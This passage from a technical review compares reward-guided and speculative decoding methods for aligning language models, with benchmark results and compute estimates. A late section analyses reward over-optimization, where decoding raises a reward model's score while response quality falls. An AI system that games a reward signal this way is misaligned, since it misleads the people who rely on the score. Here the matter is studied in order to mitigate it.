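4. At the first rejection, it samples a replacement from the positive part of q₁ · (p/q₀ − 1), renormalised, and discards the rest of the draft.

Using q₀ in step 3 keeps the decoder from rejecting tokens just because preference training made them more likely in the draft. With the ordinary acceptance rule, preference training lowered the share of accepted tokens from 33% to 8% for one pair of models.

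The method's target is the base model's probability p times the ratio q₁/q₀, the same rule as DExperts-style guidance with a small pair of models. Li, Wu and colleagues state that the method samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, but exact sampling requires the products p · q₁/q₀ to add up to 1 at every step. In the earlier three-token example, they add up to 1.05. The target probabilities for "want", "prefer" and "need" are 45%, 48% and 7%, but the algorithm produces 48%, 45% and 7%.

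On HH-RLHF, with Llama 3 8B as the base model, a 0.5B draft model and responses of up to 128 tokens, the results were:

| Method | Average reward | Runs of the base model | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 5.63 | 128 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary speculative sampling | 5.74 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Reward-shifted speculative sampling | 6.14 | 86 | 10.7 |
| CARDS | 6.41 | 791 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.37 | 1,280 | 58.0 |

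The paper reports that its method is 5.4 times faster than best-of-10, but it still takes 1.6 times as long as plain decoding. Best-of-10 took about nine times as long as a single response, so its samples evidently didn't run in parallel. The speedup would be much smaller if they had.

The rewards also call for caution because they come from a single run. Ordinary speculative sampling should produce the same distribution as plain decoding, and therefore about the same average reward. But it scored 2.00 against plain decoding's 3.21 with OPT 6.7B, and 3.85 against 3.13 with OPT 13B. The new method's gains over plain decoding, between 0.5 and 0.9, are no larger than these unexplained differences.

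Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, keep the reward model and draft a whole reasoning step at a time:

1. A small model writes n versions of the next step, each ending at a blank line.
2. The reward model scores each version, and the base model computes its probability in one pass.
3. The decoder corrects each score for the difference between the two language models: corrected score = r + (1/λ) · log( p_base / p_small ).
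4. It samples one version with probability proportional to exp(λ × corrected score).
5. If the corrected score of this version falls below a threshold, the base model writes n versions itself, and the decoder samples one of those by reward.

The correction works because p_small · exp(λ × corrected score) equals p_base · exp(λr), so with enough drafts, step 4 samples from the base model's reward-tilted distribution even though the small model wrote the text. Geuter and colleagues prove how many drafts are enough, but that number is often too large to be practical. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 2 and a chi-square divergence of 1 between the two language models, it takes about 1,000 drafts per step to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from the target. The guarantee doesn't cover the fallback in step 5, but the fallback improved results in practice.

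In tests on mathematics and science questions, the method was more accurate than the same kind of sampling from the small model alone. It also took up to 28% less time than sampling from the base model. This is a modest saving on a procedure that already needs much more computation than plain decoding, and each of the three models ran on its own GPU. The method could in principle treat the paragraphs of a chat response as steps, but it would need a reward model that can judge unfinished responses.

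Speculative methods mostly help when a GPU has processing power to spare. Geuter and colleagues cite measurements in which, at large batch sizes, a modern speculative decoder produced up to 50% fewer tokens per second than the large model alone. A busy chat service may therefore gain nothing from these methods.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues estimate that training on a single batch takes 4.0 × 10¹⁵ operations for DPO, 2.0 × 10¹⁵ for Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), and 0.25 × 10¹⁵ for FUDGE or VAS. IVR takes fewer operations than DPO mainly because it trains a 1B value model instead of the 8B base model. It takes eight times as many as FUDGE, which is what four responses per prompt over two rounds would give, so the estimate seems to leave out the extra work of sampling with guidance in the second round.

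Halving the cost of training pays off only until the cost of guidance has used up the savings. The break-even point is

number of responses = (cost of fine-tuning − cost of training the scorer) / extra cost per guided response

These estimates assume 60,000 preference pairs with responses of 300 tokens each, and they ignore the prompts. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and DPO needs another two to run a frozen copy of the model. Fine-tuning an 8B model with DPO then takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly five hours on an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Training a 1B scorer on the same pairs takes about 0.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training an 8B scorer takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

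| Guidance method | Extra operations per response | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 1B autoregressive reward model | 0.6 × 10¹² | 3.5 million responses |
| Ten candidates, 1B reward model | 6 × 10¹² | 350,000 responses |
| Best-of-16, 1B reward model | 82 × 10¹² | 26,000 responses |
| Ten candidates, 8B reward model | 48 × 10¹² | 12,000 responses |

A service that writes a million responses a day would reach the break-even point in under 40 minutes with best-of-16 and in three and a half days with the autoregressive reward model. If IVR's 50% saving held for the whole training run, guiding every fourth token with 20 candidates would use up the saved compute after about 330,000 responses. Guidance takes less compute than training for a behaviour that a team needs only a few thousand times, such as one customer's house style.

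If fine-tuning took ten attempts and training the reward model took only one, the break-even point for ten candidates with a 1B reward model would rise from 350,000 to 3.8 million responses. Using an existing reward model would make little difference at 1B, but at 8B it would move the break-even point from 12,000 to 48,000 responses. A team that can't change the base model's weights can't fine-tune it, so they only need to decide whether the better responses are worth the extra compute.

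## Results on instruction-following benchmarks

The extra compute for guidance is justified only if responses get noticeably better, and on instruction-following benchmarks they usually do. It is much harder to establish which guidance method is best. In the best-controlled comparison, a large part of the gain comes from contrasting two runs of the base model, which requires no reward model.

### What each benchmark counts as success

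Each IFEval prompt combines a task with one or more conditions that a program can check. In one prompt, the task is to write two jokes about rockets, and the conditions are to use no commas and to put six asterisks between the jokes. Instruction-level accuracy counts each condition separately, while prompt-level accuracy counts a response as correct only if it meets them all. A response with the asterisks and one comma scores one out of two at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. Both measures have a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a response that passes after the program removes its first line, last line or bold markers.

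A benchmark that checks only the format of a response can record a large improvement even when the answers get worse. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) asked a model to answer school arithmetic problems in a fixed format and scored the format and the answer separately. PASTA, a method that suppresses attention to everything except the instruction, raised correct formatting from 79.2% to 98.9% but lowered correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%.

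IHEval tests whether a model gives the system prompt priority over the user. It has aligned settings, where the two sets of instructions agree, and conflict settings, where, for example, the system prompt sets a limit of 100 words and the user asks for 300. In the conflict settings, the model succeeds only by obeying the system prompt.

The other three benchmarks use a language model as judge:

| Benchmark | Size | What earns a high score | Judge |
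|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts | Meeting every stated condition | Program |
| IHEval (rule following) | 541 prompts per setting | Meeting the system prompt's conditions, whatever the user asks | Program |
| Multifaceted-Bench | 921 prompts | Fitting the preferences in a system prompt (1 to 5) | Language model with a rubric |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 prompts | Beating a reference model's response | Language model |
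| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | Good answers in both turns (1 to 10) | Language model |

Multifaceted-Bench takes requests from five older benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and adds a system prompt that describes what a particular user wants. Each request has its own rubrics for style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the reference model's. Without this correction, a decoder can win by writing longer responses, which was the main effect of DARWIN's rewritten instructions.

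The same change can affect the judged quality of a model's answers differently from how often they meet checkable conditions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared models trained on selected subsets of an instruction dataset with a model trained on all of it. The selected subsets gave better results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results on IFEval, which tests checkable conditions.

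### Where leading models stand

In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) ran several large and small models on IFEval and newer benchmarks in May 2026. Multi-IF extends IFEval to several turns and languages, AgentIF uses instructions for tool-using agents, and the CFBench score is the share of instructions a model fully satisfies. The IFEval scores are loose prompt-level accuracies.

| | IFEval | Multi-IF | AgentIF | CFBench |
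|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 66.1 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 71.1 | 58.5 | 65.0 |
| VERIF-8B | 87.1 | 66.2 | 56.6 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 73.8 | 59.5 | 53.4 | 34.0 |

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. VERIF-8B, a small model specialised in instruction following, comes within 2 points of Claude Opus 4.7 on IFEval but trails it by 30 points on CFBench. Targeted training can evidently teach a model to meet the kinds of conditions IFEval checks without making it equally good at following other instructions. The newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement, especially AgentIF, where even Claude Opus 4.7 misses about a third of the constraints.

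Experiments with guided decoding use much smaller base models, and for these IFEval is still hard enough to be useful.

### IFEval with the same training data for every scorer

Kim and colleagues trained the scorers for SyRuP and four competing methods on the same 65,000 preference pairs, so differences in the results can't come from one method having better data. They also included OPAD, which uses no reward model. It runs the base model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference, much like SyRuP's contrastive signal.

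Kim and colleagues modified the original prompts, using GPT-4o mini to separate the task from the conditions and putting the conditions in the system prompt. For example, a request for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas became a user message asking for the itinerary and a system prompt banning commas. This suits SyRuP and OPAD, because comparing runs with and without the system prompt isolates the effect of the conditions almost perfectly. The comparison would be less clean if a user mentioned a word limit halfway through a request.

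These are the strict prompt-level scores:

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.5 | 62.3 | 65.3 | 53.1 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 31.5 | 48.8 | 65.1 | 48.5 |
| System prompt marked with asterisks | 28.4 | 62.3 | 66.6 | 52.4 |
| ARGS | 35.3 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 38.0 | 64.9 | 68.1 | 57.0 |
| OPAD | 37.7 | 65.1 | 69.2 | 57.3 |
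| DeAL | 36.9 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 57.5 |
| GenARM | 41.0 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 58.5 |
| SyRuP | 41.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 | 59.2 |

All three base models were already instruction-tuned. Guidance raises the mean by 2 to 6 points, while the prompting tricks leave it unchanged or lower it. OPAD stands out because it uses no learned reward but still scores higher than ARGS, about the same as best-of-4 and DeAL, and less than 2 points below SyRuP.

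To see which gaps mean something, treat the prompts as a random sample of n possible prompts. The standard error of a pass rate p is

SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.65 and n = 541 this is 2.05 points, so a score of 65% has a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. (The published percentages fit 539 prompts, so two probably dropped out in the rewriting. The margin stays the same.)

When two methods run on the same prompts, only prompts that exactly one method passes contribute to the difference between their scores. If d is the share of such prompts and n is the total number of prompts, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/n). Kim and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by resampling the prompts 10,000 times. For SyRuP and GenARM on Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +3.5 points, which corresponds to d ≈ 18%, or about 100 prompts.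 The total number of prompts passed differs by one between the two methods.

A gap between scores on the same base model has to be roughly 4 points to be convincing. SyRuP's gains over the base model are large enough for Qwen (9.7 points) and Llama 3.1 8B (5.9 points) but not for Llama 3.2 3B (2.8 points), where only DeAL's gain (5.2 points) is. Kim and colleagues also computed intervals for the differences between SyRuP and each of GenARM, DeAL and OPAD on all three models, and all nine include zero.

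For the means, the threshold is between 2 and 4 points, depending on how often the same prompts are hard for all three models. SyRuP is probably better than ARGS, but it is unclear whether it ranks above or below GenARM, DeAL, OPAD and best-of-4. For Qwen, the ranking also depends on the metric, because GenARM is ahead on the other three versions of the score. These margins don't include the variation from retraining the scorers with a different random seed.

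Best-of-N might also do better than the table suggests, because four samples is a small number.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

SyRuP's advantage is much clearer on IHEval, which Kim and colleagues ran only with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The scores are again strict and prompt-level:

| | One turn, aligned | One turn, conflict | Several turns, aligned | Several turns, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
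| Base model | 28.7 | 12.2 | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| OPAD | 37.0 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 6.1 |
| GenARM | 40.7 | 19.2 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| SyRuP | 45.1 | 24.2 | 49.4 | 25.0 |

SyRuP leads GenARM by 4 to 5 points on single-turn instructions, about the smallest difference detectable with 541 prompts. On multi-turn instructions, it leads by 11 and 15 points, far more than sampling error could produce.

One explanation is that the user's contradictory request appears in both runs of the base model, so subtracting one run from the other largely removes its influence and leaves that of the system prompt. This explanation is incomplete, because OPAD makes a similar subtraction and gains nothing in the hardest setting. SyRuP gives the contrast more weight, and its reward head reads the system prompt directly at every step, however long the conversation gets. Either difference could explain SyRuP's gain, and the published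 ablations don't cover IHEval. Even with SyRuP, the model fails to follow the system prompt in three out of four long conversations with conflicting instructions.

The advantage over several turns also doesn't hold on every benchmark. On SysBench, a Chinese benchmark of multi-turn conversations, SyRuP raised the instance success rate from 12.4% to 14.8% but lowered the session success rate from 6.8% to 4.4%. The session success rate is based on unbroken runs of successful turns.

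### Judged quality and the source of the gain

On Multifaceted-Bench, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, SyRuP comes first for every base model:

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| ARGS | 3.19 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| DeAL | 3.37 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| Best-of-4 | 3.60 | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| OPAD | 3.51 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| GenARM | 3.74 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
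| SyRuP | 3.95 | 4.23 | 4.32 |

SyRuP's leads over GenARM, DeAL and OPAD are statistically significant here, with intervals that all exclude zero. DeepSeek-V3, used as a second judge, ranked the five methods it scored in the same order. Length doesn't explain the lead, since SyRuP's responses with Qwen are shorter than GenARM's, and adjusting for length widens the gap from 0.21 to 0.29. The gain shrinks as the base model improves. With Qwen3 14B, SyRuP scores 4.52 and the base model scores 4.36.

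The human evidence is weaker. Twenty people compared SyRuP with GenARM on 40 pairs of responses, but Kim and colleagues had picked only pairs in which the judge model chose SyRuP. People preferred SyRuP in 55% of the 400 comparisons and GenARM in 24%, and called the rest ties. These results support the judge model's choices on those pairs, but they don't show which method people would prefer overall.

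A high score could also come from generally better writing instead of closer attention to the system prompt. To test this, Kim and colleagues scored each response a second time with rubrics that belong to other system prompts for the same request:

| | Matching rubric | Other rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| SyRuP | 3.95 | 3.58 |
| Gain | 0.70 | 0.46 |

SyRuP's score drops more than the base model's when responses are scored with the wrong rubrics, so its responses are more specific to their system prompts. But about two thirds of its gain remains under the wrong rubrics. Some of that may reflect demands that several system prompts share, and the rest looks like a general improvement in quality. The gain is also spread evenly over style, knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, at 0.66 to 0.77 points each.

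The ablation tests SyRuP's two signals separately, again with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The learned reward alone raises the score from 3.25 to 3.43, the contrastive signal alone raises it to 3.68, and both together raise it to 3.95. The contrastive signal is the stronger of the two, and alone it comes within 0.06 points of GenARM, which needs a second language model trained on 65,000 pairs. Adding the learned reward to the contrastive signal raises the score by 0.27 points, more than the 0.18 it adds alone. This fits the earlier finding that the two signals rank tokens almost independently.

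The reward head's main novelty is its cross-attention to the system prompt, which makes the clearest difference when Kim and colleagues use the reward alone. When they add the contrastive signal, the gap between this reward head and simpler ones narrows.

The reward's weight needs careful tuning. On the part of the benchmark that Kim and colleagues did not use for tuning, the score is 3.96 at the chosen weight of 0.05, on a scale whose lowest score is 1. It falls to 3.60 at 0.2, to 2.15 at 0.5, where guidance makes responses much worse than no guidance, and to 1.42 at 1. The score is less sensitive to the contrastive signal's weight, and changing that weight from 2 to 1 or 3 lowers the score by less than 0.1 points. The number of candidate tokens has little effect, with scores between 3.89 and 3.96 for 3 to 100 candidates.

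### Pretrained models on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench

The largest reported gains are for models without instruction tuning, because these models often fail to answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared Energy-Based Decoding with plain decoding and Power Sampling on five such models.

| | AlpacaEval 2: plain | Power Sampling | Energy-Based | MT-Bench: plain | Power Sampling | Energy-Based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
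| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 7.5 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 14.6 | 12.7 | 28.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 7.3 |

Energy-Based Decoding improves every model on both benchmarks, but its gains on AlpacaEval 2 vary enormously. The paper's headline result, an increase from 8.8 to 44.5 for Qwen3 8B Base, is an outlier. More than half of that increase occurs with Power Sampling, which uses no reward. Qwen3 8B Base can evidently produce good answers, but ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 rarely produces them. The model may have seen many instructions and answers during pretraining. For the other four models, Power Sampling has little effect or lowers scores, so most of their improvement must come from the reward model.

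Llama 3 8B gains the least. Its score rises from 1.5 to 3.9, or about 19 more wins in 805 comparisons. The actual gain may be smaller, because another table in the same paper gives the guided score as 1.6. The unguided scores in the two tables are identical, but the second table also has lower guided scores for mathematics, science and code. Wang and colleagues label the lower scores as averages, so the main table may show the best of several runs or settings. If the average is more representative, Energy-Based Decoding has almost no effect on this model's AlpacaEval 2 score.

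The scores are hard to interpret for two further reasons. Wang and colleagues describe them as the benchmark's standard score without specifying the length-controlled version, and their timings suggest that guided responses to open-ended prompts were longer. They also omit the comparison with best-of-16, which might do well. In their search for good settings, accuracy peaked at 81.4% with 25 candidates, the most they tried, compared with 79.2% for the best number of rewriting steps. More independent drafts may therefore help more than further rewriting.

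Wang and colleagues also compare the guided models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They set each tuned model's score to 1 and find that guidance closes much of the gap, and in some cases all of it. They then measure whether a pretrained model and its tuned version solve the same questions. Across 1,000 questions, guidance raises the average correlation from 0.26 to 0.39, which they take as further evidence that it has an effect like instruction tuning.

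Part of that rise in correlation comes from higher accuracy alone. If a pretrained model solves 2% of the questions and its tuned version solves 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.14, even if the tuned version solves everything the pretrained one does. Any method that raises accuracy also raises this ceiling, so the correlation adds little information beyond the accuracy scores.

### Models that already follow instructions

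Liu and colleagues reached a 26.0% length-controlled win rate with Iterative Value Refinement from a different starting point, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. They trained a 1-billion-parameter value model on the scores an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave to responses to 10,000 prompts. FUDGE and VAS also improved on the unguided model, but by less. With 805 prompts, the standard error of such a win rate is roughly 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues did not include best-of-N in this test, so it is also unclear here whether using a value function is better than sampling a few whole responses.

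Berdoz and colleagues used AlpacaEval's prompts and judge in yet another way. They compared Alignment-Aware Decoding directly with other ways of decoding the same model, so a score of 50% means no improvement. These are its win rates on two open models that had been tuned with DPO:

| Opponent | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| Best-of-2 | 64.6% | 65.2% |
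| Guidance by the same log-ratio, added to the starting model's logits | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Best-of-2 is a fair baseline for Alignment-Aware Decoding because the two use about the same compute. In a separate study with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 40 people made 502 comparisons and preferred Alignment-Aware Decoding to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time. The method is less reliable on very small models. For a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one of the datasets, the judge preferred greedy decoding 56% of the time, although the reward model strongly favoured the guided responses.

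### Activation steering and further training

Guided decoding also has to compete with methods that don't score tokens or drafts. Kang and Kim's method, DIRECTER, changes how strongly the model attends to the instruction. Attention compares the current position with a stored key vector for each earlier token to decide how much that token matters. At each step, DIRECTER works as follows:

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual.
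2. It runs again with the key vectors of the instruction's tokens multiplied by 100.
3. If the token that now comes first had at least half the probability of the top token in the normal run, the decoder accepts the steered prediction.
4. Otherwise it steers only half as many layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the normal prediction.

The method needs no reward model or training data, and it skips steering when the normal run leaves no plausible alternative to the top token. On IFEval, it raised the prompt-level score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 73.5 to 78.8. The share of responses that a judge model rated as accomplishing the task also rose, from 84.8% to 91.7%, so the improvement did not come at the expense of content. Gains on other models were smaller, from 0.3 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 3.2 for Qwen2.5 3B, averaged over prompt- and instruction-level accuracy.

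SEIF, by Ren and colleagues, changes the model's weights. It trains one copy of a model to write instructions that are hard to follow, and uses reinforcement learning to train another to follow them. A frozen copy checks each constraint separately, and the reward is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. Most guided decoders instead rely on a single judgement of overall preference.

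All three approaches have results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on IFEval:

| | What changes | Prompt-level metric | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRuP | Choice of tokens | Strict | 65.3 | 71.2 | 5.9 |
| DIRECTER | Attention to the instruction | Mean of strict and loose | 73.5 | 78.8 | 5.3 |
| SEIF | Model weights | Loose | 73.8 | 78.4 | 4.6 |

The three gains are about the same size, and the differences between them are well within sampling error. Guided decoding is competitive for checkable instructions on this evidence, but it has no clear advantage over steering, which takes less work to set up and adds only about 20% to the time per token. Nobody has shown whether the gains would add up if the methods were combined.

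The scores in the "after" column are not directly comparable across studies, because the same unmodified model starts at 65.3 in one study and above 73 in the others. The choice of metric explains only part of this gap, since Kim and colleagues' loose score for Qwen2.5 1.5B is just 2 points higher than their strict one. Rewriting the prompts cannot explain the rest, since it lowered Kang and Kim's baseline only from 74.4 to 73.5. Moving the conditions into the system prompt may have made them harder for the model to follow.

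Results on other benchmarks are even harder to compare. The 44.5 for Qwen3 8B Base, the 26.0% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the 71.5% for OLMo 2 7B all come from AlpacaEval, but they differ in base model, opponent or treatment of length. *W2S-AlignTree* measures instruction following by the average score from two reward models, which is not on the same scale as any of these figures.

SyRuP's largest gain is on Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose score on the loose prompt-level metric rises from 33.6 to 43.2. But Ren and colleagues measured 43.6 for the same model without guidance, so much of the gain may come from recovering what the model lost when the conditions moved to the system prompt.

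## Reward model errors and what guided decoding does with them

All the reward-guided methods described so far depend on the same argument:

1. The reward model gives higher scores to responses that follow the instruction better.
2. Guided decoding raises the score.
3. Therefore, guided decoding makes a model follow instructions better.

Nearly all the experiments so far confirm that guided decoding raises the reward model's score. It is much less certain that a higher score means a response follows instructions better. Even if this holds for most responses, it doesn't follow that guided decoding improves instruction following, because decoding searches for the responses with the highest scores, and the reward model can be wrong about those.

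### How well reward models recognise a followed instruction

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) tested this directly using 842 instructions with about five constraints each. For each instruction, one language model wrote eight responses, and annotators or programs checked every constraint in every response. The benchmark includes a pair of responses only if one met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. For example, it excludes a pair if one response keeps to the word limit but lacks the required bullet points, while the other has the bullet points but is too long.

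The benchmark scores rankings by their Kendall correlation with the annotators' preferences. This is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random guessing scores 0 on average.

| Judge | Checking listed constraints | Overall ranking | Overall ranking, system prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.489 |
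| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.238 | 0.054 | −0.062 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | – | 0.133 | 0.039 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 was the best of the dedicated reward models. Its correlation of 0.133 means it ranked about 57% of pairs correctly. For instructions in system prompts, it ranked about 52% correctly.

The scores for humans and Gemini 3 Pro come from an easier task, in which the judge receives a list of the constraints and checks them one by one. It is fairer to compare Skywork's score with the 0.513 that Gemini 3 Flash reached without a list. Even this comparison slightly favours Gemini 3 Flash, which was prompted to put instruction following first and compared responses side by side, while Skywork scored each response alone and without such directions.

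The pairs are also unusual because the same model wrote both responses and annotators removed pairs that differed much in style or writing quality. In ordinary use, a response that ignores part of the instruction is often worse in other ways too, which makes the reward model's task easier. But the annotators also removed pairs in which the response that broke a constraint was otherwise better. Those are the pairs that a reward model trained on general preferences is most likely to get wrong. The filter therefore removed both easy and hard cases, and the benchmark measures only how sensitive the scores are to constraints.

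In a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, which is closer to guided decoding, several judges each picked the best of eight responses to 300 new instructions, without any filtering of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose overall rankings had a correlation of zero on the benchmark, picked responses that met 79.6% of their constraints, which is probably close to a random choice. Picks by Skywork, the best dedicated reward model, met 81.7%, and GPT-5 mini's met 85.7%. Skywork's gain over Llama was about a third of GPT-5 mini's, from the same sets of responses.

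Skywork's near-zero correlation on system prompts is mostly due to conflicts between the system prompt and the user. About a fifth of the system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, where such conflicts are common. There, Skywork's correlation was −0.489, so it put about three in four pairs of responses in the wrong order, typically favouring the response that obeyed the user. Without the IHEval instructions, its correlation on system prompts would be about 0.17, slightly above its 0.153 on single-turn instructions. In such conflicts, best-of-N with Skywork would make a model break its system prompt more often. Better training data can probably correct this, since GenARM improved on IHEval's conflicts after training on pairs of responses that differed in how well they fitted the system prompt.

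Reward models also respond to surface features. In an example from Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and the reward model FsfairX scores a long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" slightly above a short, correct one. On a standard benchmark, FsfairX picked the better response 95% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 78% of the time when it was the shorter. Subtracting 0.001 points per character raised accuracy to 85% when the better response was shorter and lowered it to 93% when it was longer. If a user asks for fewer than 200 words, a decoder guided by the uncorrected scores will tend to favour longer responses, which may exceed the limit.

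### How a higher reward can come with a worse response

Reward over-optimization means raising the reward model's score while the quality it should measure stops improving or falls. It can happen even if the reward model is almost always right. Suppose 20% of a base model's responses are good, 79.9% are ordinary, and 0.1% have a flaw that the reward model misses, such as ignoring the instruction in a long, well-formatted answer. The reward model scores ordinary responses 0, good ones 1, and flawed ones 2. Only one random pair in 500 includes a flawed response, so the reward model would look nearly perfect in a test on random pairs.

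| Decoder | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 96% | 2% |
| Best-of-100 | 90% | 10% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| Reward-tilted distribution, λ = 3 | 77% | 8% |
| Reward-tilted distribution, λ = 5 | 57% | 42% |

As the number of samples increases from 16 to 1,000, the average reward rises from 0.99 to 1.63, but most of the good responses disappear. The reward-tilted distribution produces at most 78% good responses at any λ, because tilting raises the probability of flawed responses relative to good ones by as much as it raises the probability of good responses relative to ordinary ones.

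In *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed over-optimization in ARGS when they guided Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF prompts at strengths from 0.5 to 2. As the strength increased, the average reward rose, but the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the unguided one fell below 40%. Choosing the strength by reward alone would have led to one of the worst settings. The decline that Khanov and colleagues found was easier to notice because very strong guidance lowered the reward as well.

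### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how much quality best-of-N can lose to reward model errors. They measure these errors by ε², the squared difference between the reward model's score and the true quality, averaged over responses from the base model. Large errors on rare responses can add little to this average. In the example above, ε² is only 0.004, although the reward model is badly wrong about the flawed responses.

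The other quantity they need is coverage, which measures how much of what an ideal model would write is already common in the base model's output. For an ideal response distribution π, it is

C = E_π[ π(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

If π picks at random among the good responses, and these make up 20% of the base model's output, C is 5. If they make up 1%, C is 100. A low C therefore means good coverage. Up to a constant factor, the quality that best-of-N loses compared with π is at most

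R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √( N · ε² )

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because more samples make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second term grows with N, because more samples also bring in more of the rare responses that the reward model overrates. N is the only setting, so it can't reduce one risk without increasing the other.

With the best choice of N, the loss of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N can do better in general, although the best possible algorithm has a loss proportional to ε. If ε fell to an eighth of its value, the loss would fall to an eighth with the best algorithm but only to a quarter with best-of-N.

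Best-of-N comes close to the best possible guarantee when the maximum of π(y | x) / p(y | x) is small, not just its average. Many checkable instructions meet this condition. If a response either passes or fails, and π picks among the passing ones in the base model's proportions, the ratio is the same for all of them, so its maximum equals its average. For example, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is hard to improve on for a word limit that the base model meets 20% of the time.

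The alternative by Huang and colleagues, Inference-Time Pessimism, uses weights that grow in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially:

π(y | x) = p(y | x) · max( 0, ( r(x, y) − c ) / β )

A larger β makes the method more cautious. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The base model writes N responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The decoder finds the cutoff c at which the weights of these responses average 1.
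3. It goes through newly sampled responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

In the earlier example, β = 0.2 gives about 99% good responses and 1% flawed ones. A flawed response has only twice the weight of a good one, and a larger N does not change that. Reducing β to 0.02 raises the flawed share to about 5%, so β still needs tuning. But the computing budget no longer determines how strongly the reward model influences decoding.

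Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192, mainly on mathematics and science questions. The table shows the relative change in Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-based, 3B | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism prevents the damage from the weakest reward model but gives up part of the gain from the strongest. The comparison favours pessimism because the table uses the best β for each case while N stays at 8,192. Few users would draw that many samples, and best-of-N with the weakest reward model improved accuracy at first as N increased. These results support testing several values of N on held-out prompts more strongly than they support replacing best-of-N.

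### Putting a bound on the reward

A simpler precaution is to cap each candidate's reward. In the ARGS experiment by Wang and colleagues, a cap of 2 prevented over-optimization even at the higher strengths. The cap lowered the average reward, but GPT-4 rated the responses better.

The reward-shaping method in the same paper looks for the best reward function with values between 0 and a bound B. In its example, a base model gives a politically left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2. At λ = 1, guidance raises the neutral answer's share to 23%. Replacing the rewards with 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. With only two possible answers, this is the same as tripling λ, so the example doesn't show an advantage of shaping over raising λ.

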